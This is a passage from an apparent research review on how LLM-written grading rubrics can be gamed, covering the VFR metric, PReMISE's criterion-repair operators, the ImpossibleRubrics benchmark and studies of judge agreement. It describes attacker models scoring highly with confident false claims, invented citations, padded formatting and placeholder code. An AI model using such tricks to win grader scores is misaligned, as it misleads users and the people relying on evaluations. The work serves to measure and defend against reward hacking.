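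Changes in VFR are also hard to compare with changes in α, because VFR comes from scores for single attack responses and α from comparisons of ordinary ones. A new clause against fabricated citations might greatly reduce VFR but leave α almost unchanged, because few ordinary pairs contain fabricated citations. A clause that judges interpret differently on everyday answers might greatly lower α with little effect on VFR. Both numbers are useful to an operator, but a change of 0.01 in one has no fixed equivalent in the other.

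### New attacks and the lower bound

The measured exploitability of a rewritten criterion depends on whether the attacker has read the new version. A developer could just rescore the old attack responses. If the new text forbids credit for invented sources, old attacks that relied on them would fail, and the VFR would drop. But an attacker that had read the new text might switch to true statements with a subtle error and succeed as often as before. Testing for other weaknesses therefore requires new attacks, because rescoring old ones only tests whether the known weaknesses are fixed.

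Roy and colleagues' protocol strongly implies that they generated new attacks for the refined criteria, though they never state this outright. They call VFR adaptive because the attacker sees the text of the criterion and targets it, the attack prompt has a slot for that text, and they specify 500 attacks for each criterion. But in the refinement pseudocode, they write only that they measure each candidate "on held-out samples", which could mean either new attacks or a fixed set of old ones. New attacks are the more natural reading. If they reused old attacks, the reported fall in VFR would overstate the gain in robustness.

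Even with new attacks, one attacker may miss exploits that a stronger one would find, so Roy and colleagues call VFR a lower bound on exploitability under their protocol. If exploitability means the success rate of the best possible attacker, no attacker's true success rate can exceed it. Their attacker, Kimi-K2-Thinking, had one attempt per prompt and six strategies. An attacker that could see its scores and revise would presumably do better.

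The argument for a lower bound applies only to attacks that really succeed, but the VFR also counts genuine responses that the verifier wrongly flagged. At a precision of 72.7%, real exploits would make up only about 0.34 of the first rubric's 0.464, or 0.24 at the bottom of the interval for precision. The corrected figure of 0.40 is higher because it also adds back the exploits that the verifier missed. Both 0.34 and 0.24 are more plausible lower bounds than 0.464, although they too assume that the verifier was about as precise across all attacks as it was in the human check.

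A fall in the lower bound does not prove that exploitability itself has fallen, because a refined criterion might defeat this attacker more often and leave a better one unaffected. The bound also concerns deliberate attacks, so a VFR of 46% does not mean that nearly half of the ordinary responses in a dataset are exploits. In the human check, people found no exploits among the 17 ordinary high-scoring responses.

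### Rubrics that reward unsupported claims

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) measures exploitability differently, using a benchmark of 169 tasks that no honest answer can complete as asked. Each task has a small packet of evidence and a question that presses for a conclusion the evidence can't support. For example, the evidence may be insufficient or contradictory, or the question may have a false premise. A certificate, which the model writing the rubric never sees, lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and which claims it may not make.

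One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The packet reports no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence about hospital patients, so it doesn't support an exact probability. But one criterion in a rubric written by Claude Sonnet gives full marks for the answer 0.0%, on the grounds that there were no trials. An attack answer that confidently stated 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained why the packet doesn't yield a probability, scored 36.

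The procedure has four steps:

1. A model, the generator, writes a rubric from the question and the evidence.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer to score as high as possible.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores this answer and a fixed honest answer under the rubric.
4. A verifier, again Claude Opus 5, checks the attack answer against the certificate.

The rubric counts as exploited if the attack answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one. Because the attack answer's score is compared with the honest answer's score and not with a fixed threshold, a judge that scores every answer low does not measure as less exploitable. If it gave every answer a 4, each attack answer that violated the certificate would tie with the honest one and count as an exploit.

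Qin and colleagues tested eleven generators on 150 of the tasks. They also report results for 45 hard tasks, chosen because attacks had succeeded against at least two of three reference generators.

| Generator | Exploited, 150 tasks | Exploited, 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
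| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 11% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 10% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |

The rates on the hard tasks are high by construction, and small differences between neighbours in the table aren't reliable. The rates also depend on the mix of tasks. For three Claude generators that Qin and colleagues break down by task type, the rate was 52–60% on tasks with insufficient evidence and zero on tasks with a false premise. These percentages can't be compared with a VFR, because each rubric is specific to one prompt, the tasks are traps and success is defined differently.

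Two other rubrics serve as reference points for the results on the hard tasks. The first was the certificate rewritten as grading instructions, and the attacker never succeeded against it in 45 tries. This suggests that a sufficiently good rubric can grade these tasks safely, although the same certificate was also the standard for the verdict. The second was a crude rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging. It was exploited 64% of the time, and seven of the eleven generators wrote rubrics that were exploited more often. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can guide the attacker, and Roy and colleagues explain the high VFR of their first rubric in a similar way. But the four best generators also wrote task-specific rubrics, and these were exploited less often than the crude one, so specificity doesn't have to make a rubric easier to exploit.

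Giving the generators an extra instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence was not enough either. The rate on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was not significant after correcting for the three comparisons.

The benchmark includes a version of the companion measure that VFR lacks. On 48 answerable tasks, the judge used rubrics from three Claude generators to compare the correct answer with an unnecessary refusal and a confident wrong answer. The judge ranked the correct answer first in all 144 cases. However, the crude rubric also passed in the cases where Qin and colleagues tried it, so the test can catch a rubric that rewards refusal indiscriminately but little else.

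### How much the result depends on the rubric drawn and the models used

If a generator writes two rubrics for the same task, their text will differ, and one may be easier to exploit than the other. Qin and colleagues had three generators write several rubrics for each hard task.

| Generator | Rubrics per task | Rate with one rubric | Mean over several rubrics | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
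| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 71% | 63.3% | 27 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 96% | 81.5% | 7 of 45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 98% | 82.2% | 12 of 45 |

For Opus 4.8, the attacker succeeded against some rubrics and failed against others on 60% of the tasks. Some of this variation is noise from the rest of the procedure, since 3 verdicts changed when Qin and colleagues repeated it on 22 tasks with identical rubrics. The fall in all three averages is unsurprising, because two of the original rates were so close to 100% that they could hardly rise.

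PReMISE's figures come from one set of wordings for each dataset and version. Another run of the same refinement procedure could produce criteria with a noticeably different VFR, so an operator who refines a rubric should test the resulting text itself.

Changing the attacker made little difference to the overall success rate. With Opus 5's rubrics, the attacker from Anthropic succeeded on 16 of the 45 hard tasks, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on 15. At least one of them succeeded on 19, so the success rate of one attacker is only a lower bound on exploitability.

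Qin and colleagues also had three Claude models judge the same 60 combinations of rubric and attack answer. In four cases, the choice of judge changed whether the attack answer scored at least as high as the honest one, but the verdict on exploitation stayed the same in all 60. However, the verdict could have changed in only ten cases. In the other 50, the verifier had found no violation of the certificate, so the verdict would have been "not exploited" whatever the judge did. No changes in ten cases is compatible with a true rate of change as high as about 26%, and judges from other developers might differ more than three Claude models do.

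Measured exploitability in this benchmark depends almost entirely on which answers the verifier marks as violations, and rarely on the judge's scores. Among 2,100 recorded cases, 522 attack answers violated the certificate, and all but eight of those scored at least as high as the honest answer.

Qin and colleagues tested how the choice of verifier affects the exploitation rate by keeping 45 rubrics, attack answers and judge scores fixed and changing only the verifier. The rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol and 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash. Both of the other verifiers also flagged all 15 attacks that Opus 5 flagged, which suggests that Opus 5 applied a stricter standard of proof. The test doesn't establish which verifier was right, since all three used the same certificates and no person labelled these answers. In an earlier check, one of the benchmark's authors labelled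 40 other answers without seeing the verifier's labels and agreed with them on 38.

PReMISE relies on one verifier, which agreed with people less often (33 of 42) and whose instructions leave more to interpretation than a certificate does. A different verifier could plausibly raise or lower the first rubric's VFR of 0.464 substantially. It could also change the size of the improvement after refinement, if the two verifiers disagree more about attacks on one version of the criteria than on the other. Roy and colleagues keep the verifier fixed, which makes the comparison more consistent but can't rule out that the improvement depends on the verifier. Scoring the same attacks with a second verifier would show whether the improvement holds.

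## Whether agreement between judges protects against exploitation

An operator who can measure only one of α and the VFR will probably choose α, because it requires some ordinary response pairs and a few judge models, while the VFR requires an attacker and a verifier that people have checked. The operator might also assume that a rubric is robust if judges agree on it. On this reasoning, judges who give the same scores must all be reading the criterion the same way, so it must be clear, and a clear criterion is hard to game because few responses can fit its wording and still defeat its purpose.

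Roy and colleagues' results include a counterexample. On HH-RLHF, α is 0.805 for Inverse CAI's rubric and 0.811 for AgentEval's, yet attacks succeed 68.7% of the time against Inverse CAI's rubric and 29.5% against AgentEval's.

The wording of the criteria makes this gap less surprising. The three criteria that Inverse CAI produced for HH-RLHF favour responses that avoid abrupt punctuation, focus on empathy, and are confident and direct in tone. Judges can easily agree on which of two answers sounds more confident, but an attacker can also easily write a confident answer. A shop's chatbot that firmly promises a 60-day return window does well on tone even if the promise is false. AgentEval's four general criteria, by contrast, include accuracy, which is defined for this dataset as excluding misinformation and hallucination.

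With 500 attacks per criterion, a gap of 39 points is too large to be due to chance. The example shows that high agreement can occur with high exploitability, but the two rubrics have only seven criteria between them, which is too few to show how often this happens.

### Agreement and exploitability across rubric sources

| Rubric source | α | VFR |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 33.0% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 51.7% |
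| PReMISE, first rubric | 0.531 | 46.4% |
| AutoRule | 0.513 | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.358 | 43.9% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 29.7% |

In these averages over the datasets, higher agreement goes with somewhat higher exploitability, the opposite of what we would expect if agreement protected against exploitation. The correlation is 0.42, but six points are too few to establish a general relationship. The 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.9, and the correlation rises to 0.86 without AgentEval and falls to −0.13 without Auto-Rubric.

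The separate datasets show how unstable the relationship is.

| Dataset | AgentEval α | AgentEval VFR | Inverse CAI α | Inverse CAI VFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Expert-5K | 0.259 | 36.0% | 0.387 | 43.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 34.3% | 0.456 | 45.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.694 | 32.0% | 0.561 | 47.5% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.811 | 29.5% | 0.805 | 68.7% |

α rises down the table for both sources, but at every step VFR falls for AgentEval and rises for Inverse CAI. A reader who saw only the AgentEval columns would conclude that agreement protects against exploitation, and one who saw only the Inverse CAI columns would conclude the opposite.

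AgentEval's criteria are nearly identical on all four datasets, so most of the rise in its α must come from the response pairs. Inverse CAI generates different criteria for each dataset. Its criteria for Arena-Expert-5K reward technical depth and clear mathematical explanation, which are harder to fake than a confident tone.

### Judges can agree for bad reasons

Judges may agree because they respond to the same superficial features, whereas the argument assumes that they have applied the criterion correctly. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a pitch deck for a company offering for-profit school tutoring in China. The judges scored it above 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and confident projections. None of them accounted for China's 2021 ban on this kind of business.

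Song and colleagues then had each judge write down relevant knowledge about the task, list its own likely biases, and draw up a rubric before scoring. Claude 4.5 Opus lowered its score for the pitch deck from 9.3 to 6.5, GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 9.9. Agreement fell because two of the three judges had become better at the task, so a fall in agreement after a criterion changes does not always mean that judging has become worse.

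The mean correlation between judges' scores also fell, from 0.643 to 0.426 for texts written by DeepSeek-R1. Song and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the original agreement depended on surface features. But each judge was now also using its own rubric, which would lower agreement even if the added knowledge made no difference. In a further test, giving the judges only a shared list of dimension names restored 62% of the total agreement, so much of the fall probably came from the separate rubrics. Judges can therefore agree partly because they are scoring the same dimensions.

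LLM judges can agree with one another about as much as people do while measuring something different from what people measure. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) used answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each scored by the same five LLM judges and three people. On whether the language was acceptable, the average correlation was 0.356 between two judges and 0.357 between two people, but only 0.207 between a judge and a person. On whether the answer contained hallucinations, the corresponding figures were 0.349, 0.364 and 0.239.

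For task quality, where the judges could check whether an answer met stated constraints, the correlation between a judge and a person rose to 0.418, or 88% of the correlation between two people. This suggests that agreement is better evidence when a criterion has a checkable answer. However, Mukherjee and colleagues had only one such criterion, and some of their judges, such as GPT-4, are old.

Judges' errors don't necessarily become more independent as the judges get stronger. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs with known answers. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent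 errors would produce fewer than one such item.

Judges can share errors in either direction, but only shared leniency helps an attacker. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four LLM judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician on a sample of 50 items. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges tended to give lower scores than the human raters. α doesn't distinguish these cases. It is also calculated from ordinary responses, so it can't show whether judges would agree about an exploit. If they did, a response that fooled one judge would probably fool the others, and adding a second judge would offer little protection.

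### An experiment that raised agreement

If agreement between judges reflected a correct understanding of the rubric, raising it should also bring their ratings closer to human ratings. Han and Kim tested this on three benchmarks: SummEval (news summaries rated by experts), HealthBench (medical conversations labelled by physicians) and USR (conversational replies rated by annotators).

The procedure uses no human labels to choose or edit clauses:

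1. A model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits each rubric into separate clauses. For HealthBench, the existing criteria serve as clauses.
2. Five judges mark a set of development items as passing or failing each clause. Three of the judges are Claude models, and the others are GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.
3. The clauses on which the judges disagree most go back to Opus 5.5 for rewriting, along with the items that split the judges and the judges' reasons. At most five clauses, and never more than half, change in each rubric.
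4. The judges score new items under the original and edited rubrics.

Any careful edit might raise agreement, particularly one that adds examples. Han and Kim therefore also made a control rubric by having the same model edit an equal number of randomly chosen uncontested clauses. Across the three benchmarks, the model edited 23 clauses of each kind.

| Benchmark | Change in α (95% interval) | Change in agreement with people (95% interval) |
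|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The changes are relative to the original rubric. Each benchmark has its own measure of agreement with people, so the sizes in the last column can't be compared across benchmarks. On SummEval, α ended 0.074 above the control, so the choice of clauses mattered, but agreement with the experts showed no detectable change. On HealthBench and USR, neither outcome met the criterion Han and Kim had set in advance. Agreement with people fell on HealthBench, and the interval for the change was below zero, but the drop wasn't significant after correction for nine tests.

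Han and Kim's explanation is that an ambiguous clause has several possible readings, and the judges' scores contain no information about which one the human raters intended. The editing model picks a reading, the judges score by it, and agreement between the judges rises whether or not the reading was the right one. Consistent with this explanation, human agreement was lower after editing the contested clauses than after editing the control clauses on all three benchmarks, though every interval included zero.

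The null results are weaker evidence. Only 5 of HealthBench's 34 criteria changed, and these covered just 15% of the scored items. Han and Kim also didn't test whether the changes in human agreement were small enough to ignore. Because nobody attacked the rubrics, the experiment is only indirect evidence about exploitability. It shows that judges can agree more with each other without becoming more accurate.

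In a preliminary check in the same study, two judges agreed on a wrong verdict. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both marked it as met by a response that consisted entirely of such questions. Haiku's explanation included the correct conclusion, that the response failed the criterion, but its verdict was the opposite.

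### A precise criterion gives the attacker a precise target

Even if judges understand a criterion and apply it with perfect agreement, it could still be easy to game, because a clear criterion can be incomplete. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes how a rubric written by an LLM can omit an essential requirement or specify it only partly, so that a poor response gets full marks.

Roy and colleagues go further and argue that precise criteria help the attacker. For example, an attacker can tell from their criterion on evidence for claims that an answer needs citations and technical vocabulary, whether or not these support anything. A criterion like "helpfulness" gives the attacker no obvious feature to imitate, because so many kinds of answer could qualify.

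This is plausible, but the study's figures only partly support it. Inverse CAI's short principles are exploited more often than PReMISE's detailed criteria (51.7% against 46.4%). CritiQ also uses general qualities, which for HelpSteer3 are correctness, coherence and fluency. Attacks on these three criteria succeed 54.0% of the time, compared with 44.2% for PReMISE's 21 or so specific criteria. On HH-RLHF, however, CritiQ's only criterion is safety, and its VFR is the same as PReMISE's, at 54.0%.

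A criterion's subject may therefore matter as much as its precision. An answer that invents its facts can still be fluent, coherent and confident in tone. But AgentEval also has a criterion for clarity, which should be open to the same attack. The VFR of each criterion would show whether accuracy and helpfulness account for AgentEval's low average, but Roy and colleagues report only averages for each rubric.

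The choice of attacks may also contribute. Roy and colleagues explain that their false authority strategy suits criteria about evidence, and their impressive formatting strategy suits criteria about structure. PReMISE has many criteria of these kinds. Other strategies might expose more weaknesses in general criteria.

### Four general criteria against eighteen refined ones

AgentEval's results weaken the case for refinement. Its four general criteria, which a model wrote from a description of the task, do better on both agreement and exploitability than the constrained rubric, the more cautious of PReMISE's two refined versions.

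| | AgentEval | PReMISE, constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Number of criteria | 4 | 18 |
| α | 0.582 | 0.519 |
| VFR | 33.0% | 36.0% |
| Preference accuracy | 68.2% | 64.9% |
| Applicability | 82.4% | 57.7% |
| Specificity | −6 points | +9 points |
| Effective dimensionality | 3 | 14 |

AgentEval beats the constrained rubric on both α and VFR only on HelpSteer3 and HH-RLHF. The constrained rubric has the higher α on Arena-Expert-5K (0.286 against 0.259) and the lower VFR on UltraFeedback (32.9% against 34.3%). Even with these mixed results, an operator could reasonably ask whether deriving and refining 18 criteria is worth the effort.

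The last three rows, which Roy and colleagues measured on UltraFeedback, give part of their answer. Applicability is the share of a rubric's criteria that are relevant to a typical prompt, and AgentEval's is the highest of any source. Specificity is applicability on the rubric's own dataset minus applicability on another. AgentEval's is negative, so its criteria apply slightly more often to prompts from the other dataset and capture nothing distinctive about UltraFeedback. Effective dimensionality estimates how many independent qualities the scores measure. AgentEval has four criteria, so its maximum is four, but its scores overlap enough to reduce the estimate to three.

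These limitations matter to a developer who wants to know what is wrong with a response, because a low score for helpfulness doesn't identify a specific fault the way a low score for unsupported claims does. They matter less to someone who only wants to pick the better response, since AgentEval predicts preferences more accurately. None of these limitations explains why AgentEval should be harder to exploit.

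### Whether vague criteria are safer

Roy and colleagues respond separately to the low VFR, arguing that an attacker can do little to detectably violate a criterion that is vague or rarely applies. AgentEval's criteria apply to most prompts, so only vagueness is relevant to its result.

This reply could mean that vague criteria let fewer bad responses through, or that bad responses get through without the verifier flagging them. A VFR can't distinguish the two, because it is the share of attacks that score at least 7 multiplied by the share of those that the verifier flags. Suppose that 350 of 500 attacks score at least 7 under a vague rubric and 200 do under a precise one, and that the verifier flags 165 of the high-scoring attacks in each case. Both rubrics have a VFR of 33%, but the verifier leaves 185 high-scoring responses unflagged under the vague rubric, compared with 35 under the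 precise one. Some of those may be good answers, and others may be failures that the VFR leaves out.

The verifier's instructions make such omissions likely because they distinguish gaming from the over-scoring of a mediocre answer. An answer with one unsupported claim plainly conflicts with a criterion that requires evidence for every claim. Under "helpfulness", the same answer may only look mediocre, so the verifier is more likely to label it genuine. The undercount has limits, since the verifier must flag invented sources and several other warning signs regardless of the criterion. It would mostly affect less obvious failures, such as a wrong number in an otherwise sensible answer. The 60-day return window, which the judge missed under a vague criterion, is an example.

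Some of AgentEval's advantage could still be real. A capable judge scoring accuracy may recognise a false claim from its own knowledge, without detailed instructions. That would depend on the judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that smaller models often need more explicit criteria to tell whether a response satisfies a criterion or only appears to.

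The reply doesn't show that vague rubrics are safer. Taken literally, it is a reason to think that VFR undercounts failures under vague rubrics, because a violation that is hard to detect still harms the user. Nobody has measured the size of the undercount, but people could do so by labelling the high-scoring attack responses under both rubrics against one fixed standard, such as whether the answer would mislead the user. *ImpossibleRubrics* already uses such a standard, since its certificates don't change with the rubric the judge receives. Without this check, a three-point difference in VFR is a poor reason to prefer AgentEval's general criteria. Comparing a criterion with its own rewritten version is safer, provided that the rewrite hasn't lowered the VFR by making violations harder to recognise.

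## How criteria are rewritten to stop exploitation

Roy and colleagues rewrite each criterion separately, using a collection of responses that the judge has already scored under it. They call this collection a failure packet, although it also contains responses that the judge scored correctly. Suppose the shop with the 30-day returns limit uses the criterion "explains the returns policy clearly". The packet might include these cases:

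| Kind of case | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | An answer states the 30-day limit and scores 9 |
| Wrong acceptance | A confident answer promises 60 days and scores 8 |
| Correct rejection | An answer about delivery times scores 2 |
| Wrong rejection | A blunt one-line answer with the right limit scores 4 |
| Borderline | An answer says "about a month" and scores 6 |
| Unstable | An answer never mentions a limit, and judges disagree about it or one judge's verdict flips between runs |

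A model edits the criterion using the packet. The wrong acceptances show which loophole to close. If the model saw only those, it could deny credit to any answer that contains a number, which would also reject the answer with the correct limit. The other cases make that mistake less likely. They also provide evidence of which judge was right, which was missing when Han and Kim had a model clarify contested clauses.

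The packet's labels contain errors. Some wrong acceptances come from attacks, where the verifier sometimes labels a response an exploit only because its style looks suspicious. If such cases enter the packet, the editing model may learn to penalise the style. The other wrong acceptances come from ordinary preference pairs, where the label only identifies the better response overall. That response can still be worse on a particular criterion, and Roy and colleagues don't explain how they decide whether an ordinary response deserved its score.

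### The seven repair operators

The editing model can change a criterion only through seven kinds of edit, or repair operators. To define them, Roy and colleagues had a model explain the judge's mistakes, grouped similar explanations, and wrote operators for the failures that kept recurring. They don't let the editing model invent new operators, because it might then broaden a criterion without anyone noticing. The examples below paraphrase theirs.

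| Operator | Failure it targets | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability gate | The judge applies a criterion that is irrelevant to the prompt | Provides complete code that runs | Adds: score 0 if the prompt doesn't ask for code |
| Do-not-reward clause | The judge rewards length or formatting | Is well structured and organised | Adds: no credit for bullet points or numbered headings without meaningful content |
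| Maximum-score cap | A response with a fatal flaw scores high | Score 1–5 for factual accuracy | Adds: no more than 2 if any claim is verifiably false |
| Decomposition | One criterion mixes several qualities | Is helpful, accurate and safe | Becomes three criteria, one for each quality |
| Abstract-to-observable rewrite | The wording is too abstract to apply consistently | Shows good reasoning | Names its assumptions, works through the steps and draws only conclusions that the premises support |
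| False-positive anchor | A known exploit fools the judge | Demonstrates expertise | Adds: naming papers without discussing them, or listing terms without using them, doesn't count |
| Non-compensation rule | Minor strengths make up for a central failure | Average the sub-scores | Adds: if correctness scores below 3, the total can't exceed 2 |

The maximum-score cap limits the total when the judge finds a particular flaw, and the non-compensation rule limits it when an essential sub-score is too low. Suppose an answer gets 1 for correctness and 5 each for clarity, tone and completeness. The average is 4 out of 5, but the non-compensation rule reduces the total to 2. Neither edit helps the judge find the flaw. If an answer falsely claims that section 4.2 of a national returns code gives customers 60 days and the judge misses the error, the answer will score high for correctness and neither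 limit will apply.

Do-not-reward clauses and false-positive anchors target tricks that have already worked. A do-not-reward clause removes credit for a superficial feature, while an anchor describes an exploit and states that it doesn't satisfy the criterion. The examples closely match the attacker's strategies. The clause about headings covers impressive formatting, and the anchor about papers covers false authority. This is unsurprising, since the attacks in the packet come from the same protocol that Roy and colleagues use to measure the VFR, so a refined criterion may hold up better against these strategies than against one that nobody tried during refinement.

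An abstract-to-observable rewrite gives the judge a definite feature to look for, which an attacker can then imitate. An answer can label its assumptions and number its steps even when its reasoning is bad. The operator's effect on the VFR isn't obvious from the wording, so it needs to be tested on each criterion.

Decomposition can put the parts of a criterion in separate criteria or keep them as numbered items within one. Neither reduces the number of criteria, and no step in the published procedure deletes any. But the first rubric has 20 criteria and the refined rubrics have 18 on each dataset, and Roy and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the missing criteria were unusually easy to exploit, their removal alone would lower the average VFR.

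The applicability gate's instruction to score 0 makes sense when the judge scores a single response, as in the attacks. In the agreement test, the judge compares two responses, and 0 means that the first is much worse than the second. If the prompt has nothing to do with code, one judge might follow the gate literally and answer 0, while another might answer 5 because the responses are equal on this criterion. The paper's comparison prompt inserts the criterion's text unchanged, so it would not resolve the conflict. The published examples may be simplified, since several use a scale of 1 to 5 and PReMISE's judges score out of 10, but any gate with this wording would have the same problem.

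### Limits on length and structure

An editing model could respond to each new exploit by adding another clause, until the criterion was a long list of past attacks. To prevent this, Roy and colleagues impose limits on every rewritten criterion:

- no more than 150 words in total
- a main definition of at most 60 words, with no conditions nested inside other conditions
- at most two clauses against gaming, each of 40 words or fewer
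- at most one applicability gate
- at most three numbered sub-criteria, with no further subdivisions
- no examples tied to a particular topic

A definition and two anti-gaming clauses of maximum length take up 140 words, which leaves ten for a gate or a cap. The editing model therefore has to choose which exploits to address or find wording that covers several.

The ban on topic-specific examples keeps the criterion reusable, so a rewrite can't defeat the 60-day answer simply by stating the correct limit.

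Some outside evidence supports keeping criteria simple. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B with human scores on student essays and on responses to instructions. More complex rubrics tended to lower agreement with people, while representative examples and added context tended to raise it. PReMISE's limits are consistent with the finding about complexity, but they also rule out most of the examples that might help. Han and Kim point to a similar result in *ResearchRubrics*, where concrete examples improved rubrics and having a model expand the criteria made them worse.

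The same edit can also help one judge and hurt another. For one set of essays, Huynh and colleagues added context and three sample essays to the instructions for each of five criteria. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose on all five, for example from 0.452 to 0.554 on word choice. Llama's fell significantly on three, including word choice, where it dropped from 0.547 to 0.507. PReMISE measures exploitability with DeepSeek-V3 alone, so a rewrite that protects DeepSeek-V3 may protect other judges less.

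### The search for a better wording

Seven operators can be combined in many ways, and testing every combination would be expensive. PReMISE therefore tests each operator alone and has a model predict how the combinations will do:

1. For each operator, a model writes a version of the criterion that uses only that operator. Roy and colleagues measure the VFR, α, flip rate and paraphrase stability of all seven versions.
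2. The program lists every combination of operators up to a chosen size. With a maximum of two, there are 7 single operators and 21 pairs, or 28 sets in all.
3. Another model, the predictor, receives the original criterion, its packet, and the seven versions with their measured results. It writes a new criterion for each set and predicts its scores. The program discards any candidate that breaks the limits or that the predictor doesn't expect to lower the VFR.
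4. The program keeps a fixed number of candidates, choosing those with the largest predicted drop in VFR.
5. Roy and colleagues measure the remaining candidates on held-out development data and accept or reject each one.
6. From the accepted candidates, the program keeps those that no other candidate beats on α and VFR together.

Roy and colleagues don't report how many operators a set can contain or how many candidates survive the fourth step. Allowing up to three operators per set would raise the number of possible sets from 28 to 63, and allowing up to all seven would raise it to 127.

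Prediction saves a lot of computation. At the sample sizes of the final audit, measuring one candidate takes about 8,000 model calls: up to 1,500 for the attacks, 1,500 for α, and 2,500 each for the flip rate and paraphrase stability. Testing 28 candidates for each of 20 criteria on four datasets would take about 18 million calls. Testing only the seven single-operator versions would still take about 4.5 million, more than the total of somewhat over 3.2 million that Roy and colleagues report for all their experiments. They presumably used smaller samples during refinement, which would make the measurements less precise.

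The predictor can also discard good candidates before they are tested. The fourth step ranks candidates by their predicted drop in VFR and ignores α, so a mild edit that would lower the VFR a little without reducing agreement can be cut in favor of several aggressive ones. If the aggressive edits all fail the reliability test, the original criterion is kept even though an acceptable improvement existed.

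### The acceptance rule

A rewritten criterion c′ replaces the original c only if it meets three conditions on the development data:

VFR(c′) < VFR(c)

Rel(c′) ≥ Rel(c) − δ

PrefFit(c′) ≥ PrefFit(c) − ε

The rewrite must be harder to exploit and may lose at most δ in reliability and ε in preference fit. δ is 0 for the constrained rubric and unlimited for the unconstrained one. The paper's main text gives only the conditions on VFR and reliability, and the condition on preference fit is in the appendix.

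The omitted condition matters because a useless criterion could meet the other two. For example, if the new wording gave credit only to answers of under 20 words, judges would agree almost perfectly on which answers qualify, and most of the attacker's padded, heavily formatted responses would fail. But the criterion would no longer reflect what people want from an answer. A condition on preference fit should reject it if ε is small. Roy and colleagues don't report ε or include preference fit in the list of scores they record for each candidate, so it is unclear how strict this condition was or which measure it used.

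The reliability condition is also ambiguous. In the appendix, Roy and colleagues define Rel by three measures (α, flip rate and paraphrase stability) but don't say whether to combine them into one number or test each separately. Elsewhere, they describe the constrained rubric as allowing no loss of α on the development split, which suggests that α was the deciding measure.

None of the conditions allows for chance variation. A rewrite that doesn't change exploitability still has about an even chance of a slightly lower measured VFR, which is enough to pass the first condition. If each measurement used 100 attacks, chance alone could move a VFR of 46% by about ten points either way. Choosing the best of several candidates makes this worse, because it favours those that scored well by chance on the development data. The gain therefore has to be measured again on different data.

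Several candidates may pass. Suppose candidate A has an α of 0.55 and a VFR of 40%, B has 0.50 and 35%, and C has 0.49 and 38%. B beats C on both measures, so the program drops C. It keeps A and B because A has better agreement and B is harder to exploit. The procedure runs separately for each criterion, so someone who wants a complete rubric has to choose one of the remaining versions of each criterion.

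### A criterion with two edits

One of PReMISE's worked examples refines a criterion for code. Under the original criterion, the response should provide complete, executable code that addresses the user's request, and the judge scores it from 1 to 5 for completeness and correctness. The refined version combines two operators.

Under the applicability gate, the judge scores a response 0 if the prompt doesn't ask for code or a code change. Without the gate, a response to a question about the causes of a war could include a neat script that prints a timeline, and the judge might give it credit for the code. The gate lowers the VFR by preventing this, but answers to real programming requests remain as easy to fake as before.

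The do-not-reward clause denies credit for standard import statements and placeholder comments that contribute nothing to how the program works. Suppose a user asks for a function that checks whether an item is still within its returns period. An attacker could write a long program with several imports, a well-named function and a placeholder comment where the date calculation should be. The program looks complete at a glance, but the clause directs the judge to the missing calculation.

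The refined criterion is about 50 words long, with one gate and one short anti-gaming clause, so it's well within the limits. It can still miss a function that runs but counts the days incorrectly, because such a function contains no placeholders and a judge that can't execute the code has to find the error by reading it. Roy and colleagues don't give the VFR or α of this criterion before and after the edits, so the example shows how the method works but not how much either operator contributed.

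### Alternating attack and repair

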